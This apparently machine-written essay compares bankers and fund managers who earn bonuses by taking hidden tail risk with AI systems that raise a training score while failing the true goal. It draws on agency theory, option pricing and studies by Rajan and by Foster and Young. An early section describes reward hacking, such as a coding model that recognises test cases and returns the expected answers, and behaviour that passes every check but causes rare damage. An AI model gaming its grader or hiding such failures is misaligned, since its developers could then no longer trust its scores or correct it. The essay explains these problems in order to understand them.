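# Traders, bonuses and misaligned AI: hidden risk-taking under outperformance pay

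## The comparison and the terms it needs

Outperformance pay is a bonus or fee that grows with the return a fund earns above some benchmark. Banks and investment firms use it to reward skill, but it can also reward a trader for taking risks that rarely become visible. Several writers on AI safety have compared such a trader with an AI system that scores well on its objective while doing something its makers did not want. They seem to have arrived at the comparison independently, and it has no known original source.

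Suppose a trader at a bank runs a fund of $100 million. The benchmark is a portfolio of safe bonds that earns 4 percent a year, and the bank pays the trader a fifth of everything the fund earns above that. The trader buys the same bonds and also sells insurance against a rare default by a group of large companies, collecting $3 million a year in premiums. In nineteen years out of twenty, on average, nobody claims, so the fund returns 7 percent and the trader receives a bonus of $600,000. In the other year the companies default and the claims use up the whole fund.

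The premiums are too small for the risk. A fund that starts each year with $100 million ends it with $107 million nineteen times in twenty and with nothing once, which averages $101.65 million. The bonds alone would have given $104 million, so the strategy costs the fund's owners an average of $2.35 million a year before any bonus. The accounts don't show that cost in a year without a default, and there is about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one. Over ten such years the trader collects $6 million in bonuses, and the bank's managers, who see steady profits, have little reason to ask questions. When the loss comes, the trader may be fired but keeps the bonuses.

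An AI developer trains a system to raise a score, such as the share of programming tasks on which its code passes the tests. The score stands in for what the developer wants, which is software that works and does no harm. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and that may include behaviour that looks excellent in nearly every case the developer checks but does great damage in a rare case. Like the bank's managers, the developer sees good results and carries on.

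### Delegation and hidden action

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. The bank is the principal and the trader the agent in the example, and the developer and the AI system have those roles in the comparison. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract in which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. They argued that if both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's interest. They defined the resulting cost as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and the loss that remains after both.

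Agency theory developed in the 1970s. The overview *Agency Theory* notes that it has no standard citation for its origin. One early statement is the economist Stephen Ross's 1973 paper *The Economic Theory of Agency*. Ross wrote the payoff as w(a, θ), where a is the agent's action and θ is chance, and the agent's fee as f(w), a function of the payoff alone. The agent picks the action that maximizes the agent's expected utility under that fee. The principal anticipates this choice and looks for the fee schedule that leaves the principal best off. Ross pointed out that even a principal who knew exactly how the agent would respond, and so could order the right action, would still have to monitor whether the agent took it.

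Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this the problem of hidden action. The older name, moral hazard, comes from insurance, where a fire policy makes the owner less careful and can even create a motive for arson. In Arrow's standard case, the principal cannot observe the action and cannot infer it from the outcome, because the outcome depends partly on chance. The trader's case fits this description. The bank's managers see the returns but not the actions behind them, and a good year could come from skill, luck or the sale of disaster insurance. Even a manager who suspects the truth may be unable to act on it, because the problem also covers actions that a court could not verify (CORE Econ, *Market successes and failures*).

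A contract cannot reward or punish what nobody observes, so pay has to depend on imperfect signals. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that in his model any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. The hidden action in that model is effort, which the agent dislikes and which shifts the whole range of outcomes upward. Hidden risk-taking, by contrast, improves the result in most years and ruins it in a few, so a principal who pays more for good years may simply encourage more of it.

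Agents' behavior also depends on more than pay. Arrow observed that physicians fit the definition of an agent almost perfectly, since patients cannot judge their diligence, yet physicians' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Professional ethics and reputation do much to keep physicians diligent.

### The financial terms

A benchmark is the return against which the principal compares the agent's result. The case for using one comes from the same research. A manager whose pay follows the firm's share price alone gains from a general boom and loses in a general slump, though neither is evidence of how well the manager performed. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains, it is better to tie pay to the share price relative to similar firms. The comparison removes the luck that the manager shares with those firms, but not the effect of a risk that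 only the manager has taken. The trader in the example earns the entire bonus from such a risk.

Leverage means borrowing, or using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), to hold a position larger than one's own funds. Suppose a bank puts in $10 million of its own and borrows $90 million at 4 percent. If the position earns 7 percent, the bank makes $7 million, pays $3.6 million in interest and keeps $3.4 million, a return of 34 percent on its own money. If the position falls 10 percent, the bank loses all of its own $10 million.

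An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price by an agreed date. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium, but if the buyer uses the option, the seller owes a sum that can be many times larger. For example, someone who sells options to sell shares at a price far below today's earns a small income in ordinary times and loses heavily in a crash. This small chance of a very large loss is called tail risk, and the trader who sells default insurance bears it too.

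Limited liability caps what a party can lose, and others bear any loss beyond the cap. When a company fails, for example, its shareholders lose only their investment, and its lenders bear the rest. Jensen and Meckling argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would keep most of the gain if a risky investment succeeded and the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. They compared the owner's position to playing poker with borrowed money and only a small stake of one's own to lose. They also described shares in an indebted company as an option on the company, because the shareholders can either pay off the debt and keep what is left or leave the company to its lenders.

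For example, a firm that owes $90 million might choose between a project that pays $100 million for certain and a gamble that is equally likely to pay $150 million or $50 million. Both pay $100 million on average.

| Project | Average total | Average to shareholders | Average to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million for certain | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| $150 million or $50 million | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
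| $140 million or $40 million | $90 million | $25 million | $65 million |

The shareholders prefer the gamble to the safe project, even in the worse version on the last line, which destroys $10 million of value on average. But Jensen and Meckling pointed out that lenders who foresee the gamble will pay less for the debt at the outset, so the owner bears the cost. The owner can profit at the lenders' expense only if the lenders fail to see the risk or expect somebody else to cover it.

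### Scores and goals

In the AI half of the comparison, training takes the place of pay. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a grader scores its answer. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person who rates answers, or a second model that predicts such ratings. An algorithm then changes the model's numbers slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats over many tasks. In one common version, the size of each change depends on the answer's score minus the average score of other attempts at the same task, so the average serves as a kind of benchmark.

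The word "reward" can mislead here. A trader already wants money before the bank offers a bonus, and can spend the bonus. A model's reward is a number used to calculate how training changes the model. If the grader misses a fault, the number stays the same, so training does nothing to correct the fault.

A model's score is the measure, and what its developer wants is the true goal. A coding model might learn to recognise the test cases and return the expected answers without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A misaligned optimiser is a system that is good at raising its measure but harms or neglects the true goal. Code that cheats on tests often looks wrong to anyone who reads it. The trader's case is closer to code that passes every test properly but destroys a customer's data under a condition no test includes.

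Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's claim that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The better-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Unintended Consequences, *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*).

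Economists have a more exact result of the same kind. In 1991 Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed that weak incentives can work better than strong ones when a job combines several tasks and some important ones are hard to measure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of schoolteachers. Pay that depends on test scores can draw teaching time away from creativity and independent thinking, and a fixed salary may then produce a better balance.

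### Rajan's warnings

In finance, the omitted item was tail risk. Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, warned about it two years before the financial crisis began. In *The Greenspan Era*, a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Rajan (2005) compared the bank managers of the 1950s and 1960s with modern investment managers. The earlier managers drew largely fixed salaries and feared a run by depositors, so they were very cautious. Modern managers' pay rose with returns, especially returns relative to competitors. Good results also brought in new money and higher fees, while poor results drove away much less money, so these managers had more to gain from risk than to lose.

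Rajan thought managers would favour risks that investors could not see, and that tail risks were the easiest to hide from anyone who relies on periodic reports. He gave the example of a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. The premiums are compensation for the risk of default, but they arrive steadily and the portfolio looks no more volatile than before, so the manager seems to beat the comparison group until the borrower defaults.

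*Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) explains how a benchmark creates an opportunity for hidden risk-taking. Investors know that a manager can always raise returns by taking more risk, so they compare managers who follow similar strategies. A manager can then stand out by adding a risk that the benchmark lacks and investors cannot observe. Rajan cited American money market funds, supposedly riskless, that had used derivatives to raise returns and nearly lost investors' principal when interest rates rose quickly in 1994. He also cited hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds. Their worst average monthly loss between 1990 and 1997 was 2.58 percent, but they lost 6.45 percent in September 1998 and another 6.09 percent in October. In both cases, tail risk became visible after years of calm, though neither case isolates the effect of pay.

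Rajan also expected managers to copy one another, since a manager who fails along with everyone else has an excuse. Herding can push prices far from their underlying value, which makes a sudden correction more likely. He presented all this as a possibility that nobody could confirm until the system was severely tested, and he held that financial development had on balance made the world better off. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He started from what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which placed great trust in private interest and technological change.

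By January 2008 banks were reporting enormous losses on securities backed by American mortgages. Morgan Stanley had written off $9.4 billion in a single quarter and raised its bonus pool by 18 percent. Fund managers divide returns into beta, the payment for bearing market risks that anyone can take on cheaply through an index fund, and alpha, the value added by the manager's own ability. In the *Financial Times* article *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed*, Rajan (2008) wrote that real alpha is scarce and that managers without it too often create "fake alpha", returns that look like skill but are payment for bearing a hidden tail risk. Banks had been rewarding this fake alpha.

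Rajan's example was a manager who bought the top-rated slices of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans cut into layers of differing risk. These slices paid 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more than corporate bonds with the same rating. The extra return compensated for a small chance of default, but a manager who disclosed only the rating looked like a genius, and leverage multiplied the effect. Rajan compared judging such a manager to judging someone who writes earthquake insurance, which requires waiting until some earthquakes have happened. Annual bonuses are paid much sooner. He concluded that pay practices had "probably contributed" to the crisis, but he supported this with examples rather than a measurement.

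Within a week, the economist Peyton Young extended the argument from bankers to hedge funds. In *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, Young (2008) wrote that hedge fund managers typically receive 20 percent of the excess returns they generate and can collect large sums before the fund collapses.

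## Bonuses that share gains but not losses

Performance fees like the ones Young described follow a simple formula:

bonus = b × max(0, R − B)

The trader's bonus is b × max(0, R − B), where R is the fund's result for the year, B is the benchmark result and b is the trader's share. The term max(0, R − B) equals R − B when the trader beats the benchmark and zero otherwise. With a 10 percent share, a trader who finishes £10 million ahead of the benchmark receives £1 million. A trader who finishes £10 million behind receives no bonus but repays nothing. This is called asymmetric pay because it rises with gains but does not fall as losses grow.

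### The bonus as an option

A call option is the right to buy something at an agreed price. If the agreed price of a share is £50, the option is worth £10 when the share ends the year at £60 and nothing when it ends at £40. The trader's bonus amounts to a fraction b of a call option on the fund, with the benchmark as the agreed price. The trader gets this option as part of the job, while an investor would pay a premium for it.

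Options are worth more when the underlying price swings more widely. Suppose the trader has an even chance of finishing £10 million ahead or £10 million behind. The bonus is £1 million half the time, or £0.5 million on average. If the swings grow to £20 million in each direction, the average bonus doubles to £1 million, because the larger gain raises the bonus while the larger loss cannot push it below zero.

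The same thing happens when outperformance follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. The average of max(0, R − B) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. With σ at £10 million and b at 10 percent, the expected bonus is about £0.4 million. If the trader doubles the fund's leverage, and borrowing costs no more than the benchmark return, every gain and loss against the benchmark doubles and the expected bonus rises to about £0.8 million. The bank's expected gain before the bonus is still zero, so the extra pay adds to the bank's expected loss.

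For a trader whose average outperformance is m, the expected bonus is b × [mΦ(m/σ) + σφ(m/σ)], where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. Four cases, all with a 10 percent share, compare the effects of skill and volatility on the expected bonus.

| Average outperformance | Standard deviation | Expected bonus | Bank's average gain after bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
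| £0 | £10 million | £0.40 million | −£0.40 million |
| £0 | £20 million | £0.80 million | −£0.80 million |
| £5 million | £10 million | £0.70 million | £4.30 million |
| −£5 million | £20 million | £0.57 million | −£5.57 million |

An unskilled trader with high leverage earns more than a skilled one who makes the bank £5 million a year. Even a strategy that loses £5 million a year on average pays the trader more than the strategy in the first line, because it is more volatile. Starting from the first line, an extra pound of average profit adds 5p to the expected bonus, and an extra pound of standard deviation adds 4p.

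A symmetric bonus, under which the trader pays back b times any shortfall, would remove this effect because its average depends only on average outperformance. In *Adverse Risk Incentives and the Design of Performance-Based Contracts* (1989), Mark Grinblatt and Sheridan Titman used option pricing to study a range of fee contracts. They found that the incentive to distort risk disappears for managers who buy and hold or rebalance to fixed proportions when penalties for poor results outweigh rewards for good ones.

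Asymmetric pay is expensive even if it changes nobody's behaviour. If one trader finishes £10 million ahead and a colleague finishes £10 million behind, the bank has made nothing but owes a £1 million bonus. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) estimates this cost for investors in nearly 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The funds' contracts set an average performance fee of 19.0 percent of profits, but investors paid 49.6 percent of their combined profits. Half of the gap arose because investors could not set one fund's losses against another's gains. Most of the rest arose because investors withdrew, or managers closed their funds, after losses that would otherwise have reduced later fees. In 2008 the funds together lost $147.1 billion before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees.

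### Long shots and rare disasters

The formula rewards volatility of any shape, but over a single year it does not favour the strategy in Rajan's warnings, which produces small steady gains and a rare disaster. Three bets, each with an average result of zero, illustrate this.

| Bet against the benchmark | Bonus in a winning year | Expected bonus in one year | Expected total if the first losing year ends the job |
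|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss: gain or lose £3.8 million | £0.38 million | £0.19 million | £0.38 million |
| Rare disaster: gain £2 million in 19 years out of 20, otherwise lose £38 million | £0.20 million | £0.19 million | £3.8 million |
| Long shot: lose £2 million in 19 years out of 20, otherwise gain £38 million | £3.80 million | £0.19 million | £0.2 million |

Over one year, a trader who cares only about average pay has no reason to prefer a bet with a rare, large loss to one with a rare, large gain. If a bet breaks even on average, its probability-weighted gains and losses are equal. Reversing the bet swaps them, so the expected bonus stays the same.

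The last column adds repeated payouts and an employer who judges by track record. A trader who risks a rare disaster collects 19 bonuses on average before the first loss, while a trader who bets on a long shot will probably lose the job in the first year. Risking the rare disaster is therefore worth 19 times as much to the trader as betting on the long shot. That advantage also depends on the cap on the trader's losses. If the trader had to pay back 10 percent of the £38 million loss, the £3.8 million payment would exactly cancel the expected bonuses.

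People who dislike uncertainty can have the same preference in a single year. A 95 percent chance of £0.2 million is worth the same on average as a 5 percent chance of £3.8 million, but most people would rather have the first.

*Nickels versus Black Swans*, a working paper by Malliaris and Yan, calls strategies with small frequent gains and occasional dramatic losses "nickel strategies", and those with small frequent losses and occasional dramatic gains "Black Swan strategies". In their model, nickel strategies are more popular because managers worry about their reputations. But in a draft of a related paper, *Reputation Concerns and Slow-Moving Capital*, they found that only managers with average reputations prefer strategies that risk rare disasters, while those with very high or very low reputations prefer long shots. A manager whom investors already distrust may need a spectacular success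 to win them back. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, concluded that taking hidden tail risk is the best way to make investors overestimate a manager's skill, and that impatient managers are more likely to do it.

### Gambling for resurrection

A trader who has already lost heavily has more reason to bet on long shots. Suppose the trader with a standard deviation of £10 million a year is £10 million behind the benchmark at the end of September. Results over the last quarter have a standard deviation of £5 million, so the chance of earning any bonus is about 2 percent and the expected bonus is about £4,000. If the trader quadruples the leverage, the chance rises to 31 percent and the expected bonus to about £400,000. The chance of ending the year more than £30 million behind also rises, from almost nothing to 16 percent, but the bonus is zero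 however far behind the trader finishes. Taking large risks after losses because there is little left to lose is called gambling for resurrection.

A trader who is £10 million ahead at the end of September can also gain by quadrupling the leverage. The expected bonus rises from about £1 million to £1.4 million, the same increase of nearly £0.4 million, so both traders have an equal incentive to gamble if they care only about average pay. But for the trader who is ahead, the gamble would cut the chance of a bonus from 98 percent to 69 percent, so someone who dislikes risk may well refuse.

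Owners of a nearly insolvent bank are in a similar position to the trader who is behind, since limited liability leaves most of any further loss to depositors or the deposit insurer. This incentive to gamble is the conventional explanation for the failures of American savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, in the 1980s. Macroresilience's blog post *Negatively Skewed Bets and Fraud* (2009) objected that 50-50 gambles make sense only for owners who have spread their wealth over many investments. An owner with most of their wealth in one lender would prefer to maximise the chance of a good outcome and accept a small chance of a very bad one. Deposit insurance makes this easier, since borrowing costs do not rise to match the risk.

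Banks in trouble do not necessarily gamble either. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) examined American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that distressed banks reduced their risk and leverage. They slowed their lending, issued shares and cut dividends. These banks may still have had incentives to gamble, but other pressures were evidently stronger.

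### Contests between managers

Many fund managers earn bonuses for their rank among competitors. The finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks gave a typical example in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article in strategy+business. A manager in the top quarter of comparable funds receives a full year's salary as a bonus, a manager in the second quarter receives half of that, and everyone below the median receives nothing, whether they finish just below it or last. The fund company's fee is a percentage of the money it manages, so the uneven flows of money that Rajan described give it similar incentives.

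A fixed prize gives leaders a reason for caution that the formula bonus does not. If each of the two traders above instead won a set sum for beating the benchmark, quadrupling leverage would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 2 to 31 percent and lower the leader's from 98 to 69 percent. A wider margin would earn the leader nothing extra, so even a leader indifferent to risk would avoid the extra leverage.

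Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this pattern in 334 growth-oriented American mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. They treated each calendar year as a contest, sorted funds into winners and losers by their returns at mid-year, and compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after that point. The losers tended to increase their volatility more than the winners, and the difference grew over the years as investors paid more attention to performance.

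The finding depends on how researchers measure volatility. Brown and colleagues used monthly returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the effect disappeared with daily returns, and traced the difference to a bias in the monthly estimates. Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, report that later researchers defended the monthly tests as more robust, and that another researcher argued that winners may gamble more than losers. A leader who expects a rival to gamble may have to take risks to stay ahead.

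### Managers who dislike risk

The calculations so far mostly assume a trader who cares only about average pay. *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter 1999, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2000) solves the problem for a manager who dislikes risk. The manager receives a fixed sum plus a share of the fund's value above a benchmark on a single future date, and can trade continuously until then. The fund's value cannot fall below zero, and the manager cannot hedge the bonus privately. Carpenter's lecture slides, *Managerial Risk Incentives*, explain that without this last condition, the manager would in effect sell the bonus in a private account and then make the fund as volatile as possible.

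This manager earns no more for finishing just below the benchmark than for losing everything. The manager's best plan is to let the fund fall to zero in the worst market conditions and use the money this frees to finish well above the benchmark in all others. Carpenter proved that with this plan, the fund never ends between zero and a certain point above the benchmark.

In a simpler version with fair bets, suppose the fund and the benchmark both stand at £100 million, and the manager receives 10 percent of any excess. The manager has £1 million of other wealth and values total wealth by its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. This manager would refuse any fair bet with private money, but the manager's best choice with the fund is a bet with a 58 percent chance of reaching £172 million and a 42 percent chance of losing the whole fund. If the manager's share rises to 20 percent,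 the chance of losing the fund under the best bet falls to 36 percent. The larger share makes the manager's income more sensitive to the fund, so the manager chooses a safer bet.

Carpenter found that giving the manager more options also reduces volatility in the full model. This result holds when the benchmark is riskless and the manager's aversion to risk stays constant or declines as their wealth grows. Carpenter also showed how risk changes over time when aversion declines with wealth and market conditions are steady.

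- When the fund is far above the benchmark, the manager takes about as much risk as with private money.
- Close to the payment date, a manager who is ahead may take less risk than that. If the fund stands at £110 million and the benchmark at £100 million, a 1 percent fall in the fund cuts the bonus by 11 percent.
- As the fund's value falls towards zero, the proportion in risky assets rises without limit.

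Stephen Ross, who wrote the 1973 paper on agency, reached a more general result in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004). Ross proved that no pay schedule makes every agent more willing to take risks. Let f(x) be the pay for a result x, and let A(w) measure the agent's aversion to risk at wealth w. If f is smooth and rising, the agent's aversion to risk in the result itself is

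A(f(x)) × f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x)

The last term is the effect of the option-like curve, which makes the agent more willing to take risks. A steeper slope f′(x) has the opposite effect, because the agent's pay then changes more for each pound the fund gains or loses. Pay also makes the agent richer or poorer, which changes A. The net effect depends on the agent and on how the fund is performing.

Neither result fixes the bonus formula for a trader who is indifferent to risk. For that trader, A is zero, so only the effect of the curve is left, and doubling leverage still doubles the expected bonus. Carpenter's model also predicts extreme risk-taking after heavy losses. The two papers do refute the general claim that more option-like pay always produces more risk.

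### High-water marks and long careers

Carpenter's manager receives one payment, but hedge funds usually pay performance fees repeatedly, subject to a high-water mark, which is the highest value the fund has reached. If a fund rises from £100 million to £120 million, the manager earns a fee on the £20 million gain. If it then falls to £90 million, the manager earns no further performance fee until it passes £120 million. The contract resembles a series of call options, each with a higher agreed price than the last.

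Stavros Panageas and Mark Westerfield showed in *High-Water Marks* (2009) that paying fees only on gains above a high-water mark can restrain even a manager who is indifferent to risk. According to Drechsler's description of their result in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks* (2010), the manager keeps a constant proportion of the fund in the risky asset, however far the fund is below the mark. The manager limits risk because a large loss would postpone all later fees. Their model has no final date and no management fee, and the mark resets immediately after each new high. It also assumes that investors never dismiss the manager while any money is left and that the manager has nothing to gain elsewhere.

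Drechsler added dismissal, management fees and an outside payoff, such as the chance to start another fund. Carpenter's slides reproduce the solution, which simplifies to

proportion in the risky asset = (e/σ² + 2a/e) × (X − D)/X

Here e is the risky asset's expected return above the interest rate, σ is its volatility, and X is the fund's value divided by its high-water mark. The term a combines the manager's impatience with the rates at which investors withdraw and funds close. D depends on the terms of dismissal and the outside payoff, and is zero in Panageas and Westerfield's case.

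Suppose σ is 20 percent, a is 5 percent and D is zero. A manager who expects the asset to beat the interest rate by 4 percentage points a year invests 3.5 times the fund's value in it, borrowing the difference. A manager who expects an advantage of 1 point invests more than ten times the fund's value, and the multiple grows without limit as e approaches zero. The high-water mark therefore restrains managers who have a real advantage to exploit over many years, but not the trader in the bonus example, whose expected outperformance is zero.

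If investors dismiss the manager when the fund falls to half its high-water mark, and the outside payoff is small, D is 0.5. The factor (X − D)/X is then one half at the mark, one third when the fund is 25 percent below it, and zero at dismissal. If the outside payoff is generous enough that D is −0.5, the factor rises from 1.5 at the mark to 2 when the fund has lost half its value, so the manager takes more risk in the hope of recovering. In the published version, Drechsler (2014) concluded that managers with poor alternatives, strict investors or high management fees reduce risk after losses, and that other managers increase it.

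Other models support parts of this. In Lan, Wang and Yang's *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (2013), even a manager who is indifferent to risk cuts leverage after losses for fear of liquidation. But *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* describes a model in which the management fee encourages risk-taking because it insures the manager's income. The difference from Drechsler probably comes from dismissal, since managers have more reason to limit risk if they would lose the fee along with their job than if it continues after any loss. When the fee-structure model includes closure after large losses, managers no longer simply take more risk the further they fall below the mark.

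The manager in Drechsler's model chooses only how much to invest in a single risky asset. The asset's price moves continuously and investors see losses at once, which is why the threat of dismissal works. But a manager who sells insurance against a rare default can go for years without a loss for investors to react to.

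## How hidden tail risk passes for skill

Investors who cannot see a manager's positions have to judge the manager by past returns, but a long run of steady gains is much weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can copy the returns of a skilled one for years, with a good chance of never being found out.

### Selling insurance with the whole fund

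Suppose a fund holds $100 million, the benchmark return is zero, and the manager receives 20 percent of any gain. The manager cannot pick good investments but can sell options at a fair price. The manager's strategy has three steps.

1. The manager chooses an event with a 10 percent chance of happening during the year, such as an unusually large rise in a share index, and sells contracts that each pay $1 million if it happens. A fair price is $100,000 per contract.
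2. The manager sells as many contracts as the fund can cover. With 111 contracts, the premiums come to $11.1 million, and the fund and premiums together just cover the full payout of $111 million.
3. If the event does not happen, the fund keeps the $11.1 million and the manager collects a fee of $2.2 million. If it does happen, the buyers of the contracts take everything.

The fund borrows nothing, and the buyers pay a fair price. A 90 percent chance of gaining $11.1 million balances a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million, so the investors gain nothing on average, even before they pay fees. But the fund has a 59 percent chance of five good years in a row.

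Foster and Young illustrated this with an imaginary manager called Oz. Oz also earns 4 percent on government bonds, charges a yearly management fee of 2 percent and leaves the gains in the fund to grow. Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in the first five years. If the fund collapses, Oz can open another under a different name.

A manager who wants a longer clean record can sell insurance against a rarer event. The following figures assume the fund starts each year with $100 million and the manager's career ends with the first disaster.

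| | 10 percent chance of ruin each year | 2 percent chance of ruin each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a surviving year | $11.1 million | $2.04 million |
| Fee in a surviving year | $2.2 million | $0.41 million |
| Chance of a clean record after five years | 59 percent | 90 percent |
| Expected fees over the first five years | $8.2 million | $1.9 million |
| Expected fees over the whole career | $20 million | $20 million |

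The manager collects nine fees on average before a disaster with a 10 percent yearly chance, and 49 before one with a 2 percent chance. Each fee is smaller when the disaster is less likely, by exactly enough to keep the average total the same. Because the bets are fair, the gains before the disaster average $100 million in total, which is the amount the disaster will destroy. The manager receives a fifth of those gains, or $20 million on average.

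A rarer disaster therefore lets the manager look skilled for longer, but it doesn't raise the expected fee. A manager who wants fees soon would prefer the more frequent disaster, which pays four times as much over the first five years. Looking skilled becomes valuable when it attracts new money. If the fund grows by 10 percent a year while its record stays clean, expected fees over 40 years are about $98 million with the rarer disaster and $66 million with the more frequent one.

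### Losses larger than the fund

The equal lifetime fees also depend on a cap, since a fund of $100 million can lose no more than $100 million. A trader at a large bank can lose far more than the sum set aside for the trades. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, modelled an agent who shares in gains, pays nothing towards losses, and keeps the job until the first large loss. With a hurdle of zero, the agent's expected total pay is approximately

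γ × E⁺ × F⁺/(1 − F⁺)

Here γ is the agent's share, E⁺ is the average gain in a good period, and F⁺ is the chance that a period is good. The last term is the expected number of good periods before the first bad one. It rises as bad periods become rarer, from 9 when F⁺ is 90 percent to 99 when F⁺ is 99 percent.

For the $100 million fund, the formula gives $20 million regardless of the chance of ruin, because the premium shrinks as the disaster becomes rarer. The result changes if the loss can grow instead. Suppose a trader with a 20 percent share makes $2 million in every good year on fair bets.

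| Yearly chance of disaster | Loss in the disaster | Trader's expected total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $18 million | $3.6 million |
| 2 percent | $98 million | $19.6 million |
| 1 percent | $198 million | $39.6 million |

The trader's expected pay is always a fifth of the loss someone else will eventually bear. The trader therefore earns more by making that loss rarer and larger, and the annual results look identical until the disaster.

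Taleb and Sandis drew particular attention to bets that lose money on average. If the loss in the middle row were $150 million instead of $98 million, the trader's expected pay would stay at $19.6 million, while the bank would lose an average of about $1 million a year before paying any bonus. An agent paid this way has a financial reason to care how often the disaster happens, but not how large it is.

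The principal can't easily learn the true average from past results either. When a distribution has a long tail of losses, most observations are better than its average. Taleb and Sandis calculated one example, with a tail as heavy as the one behind the "80/20" rule, in which more than 90 percent of observations were better than the average. Success also tends to bring an agent more money to manage, so the position may be at its largest when the loss arrives. Taleb and Sandis illustrated this with IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept growing while no losses appeared, until it failed in the subprime crisis.

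### What a track record can prove

Foster and Young's theorem turns the example of Oz into a general result. Let x be the factor by which a fund outgrows its benchmark in a year, so that x is 1.03 for a manager who beats it by 3 percent. A manager without skill can sell fairly priced contracts that leave the fund with x times the benchmark result with probability 1/x, and with nothing otherwise. Repeating this every year copies any chosen sequence of outperformance x₁, x₂, …, x_T with probability

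1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The construction works whether the benchmark is a safe bond or a share index. Foster and Young calculated the chance that a copied record survives.

| Yearly outperformance | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3 percent | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5 percent | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10 percent | 62% | 39% | 15% |

More frequent reports do not help expose hidden tail risk. A manager who has to publish results every day can mimic a tiny amount of outperformance each day and have the same chance of surviving the year as one who reports less often.

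The theorem's bound on fees follows from these probabilities. Suppose a contract pays a skilled manager a total of M for beating the benchmark by 3 percent in each of ten years. An unskilled manager who tries to copy that record has a 74 percent chance of receiving M, and so expects at least 0.74M. The unskilled manager delivers only 74 percent as much to the fund on average, so their expected fee per dollar of expected final value is at least as high as the skilled manager's. The bound holds for every fee formula that never requires the manager to pay.

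Even a perfect ten-year record is weak evidence of skill. If ten of 100 managers really can beat the benchmark by 3 percent every year and the other 90 copy them, all ten skilled managers and about 67 of the copiers will have perfect records after ten years. An investor who picks one of these 77 at random has a 13 percent chance of finding a skilled manager, compared with 10 percent at the start.

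Extraordinary growth would be better evidence of skill. A manager who makes fair bets and has no skill has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the benchmark's value. But a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3 percent a year needs about 101 years to do so. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* proposes a statistical test that corrects for tail risk that has not yet shown up in the returns. It assumes only that an unskilled manager's excess returns average zero, whatever has happened before. The test is conservative, but it loses little power when the investor demands very strong evidence.

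Skilled managers can also sell disaster insurance to make their real alpha look larger. Lagziel and Lehrer (2015), in *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, gave an example in which competition leads two capable firms to choose a bad investment. An investor promises new money to whichever firm earns more this year. Each firm can buy a bond that pays 5 percent for certain or one that pays 5.1 percent with 60 percent probability and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.06 percent. Both firms know these payoffs, but a firm that buys the worse bond beats a rival with the safe one 60 percent of the time. In the only equilibrium, where neither firm gains by switching alone, both buy the worse bond.

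The bad outcome in that example is too common to count as tail risk, but the example shows that choosing skilled managers is not enough. Lagziel and Lehrer also proved that an investor can design a good bonus for any set of possible investments by tying the bonus to the differences between the firms' earnings, but the only bonus that works for every possible set does not depend on results.

### Deferral, clawback and penalties

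Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, found that no pay scheme based only on past returns separates skilled managers from unskilled ones. They concluded that postponing bonuses or clawing them back after losses would not stop unskilled managers from exploiting fee contracts unless investors could also see their positions and strategies.

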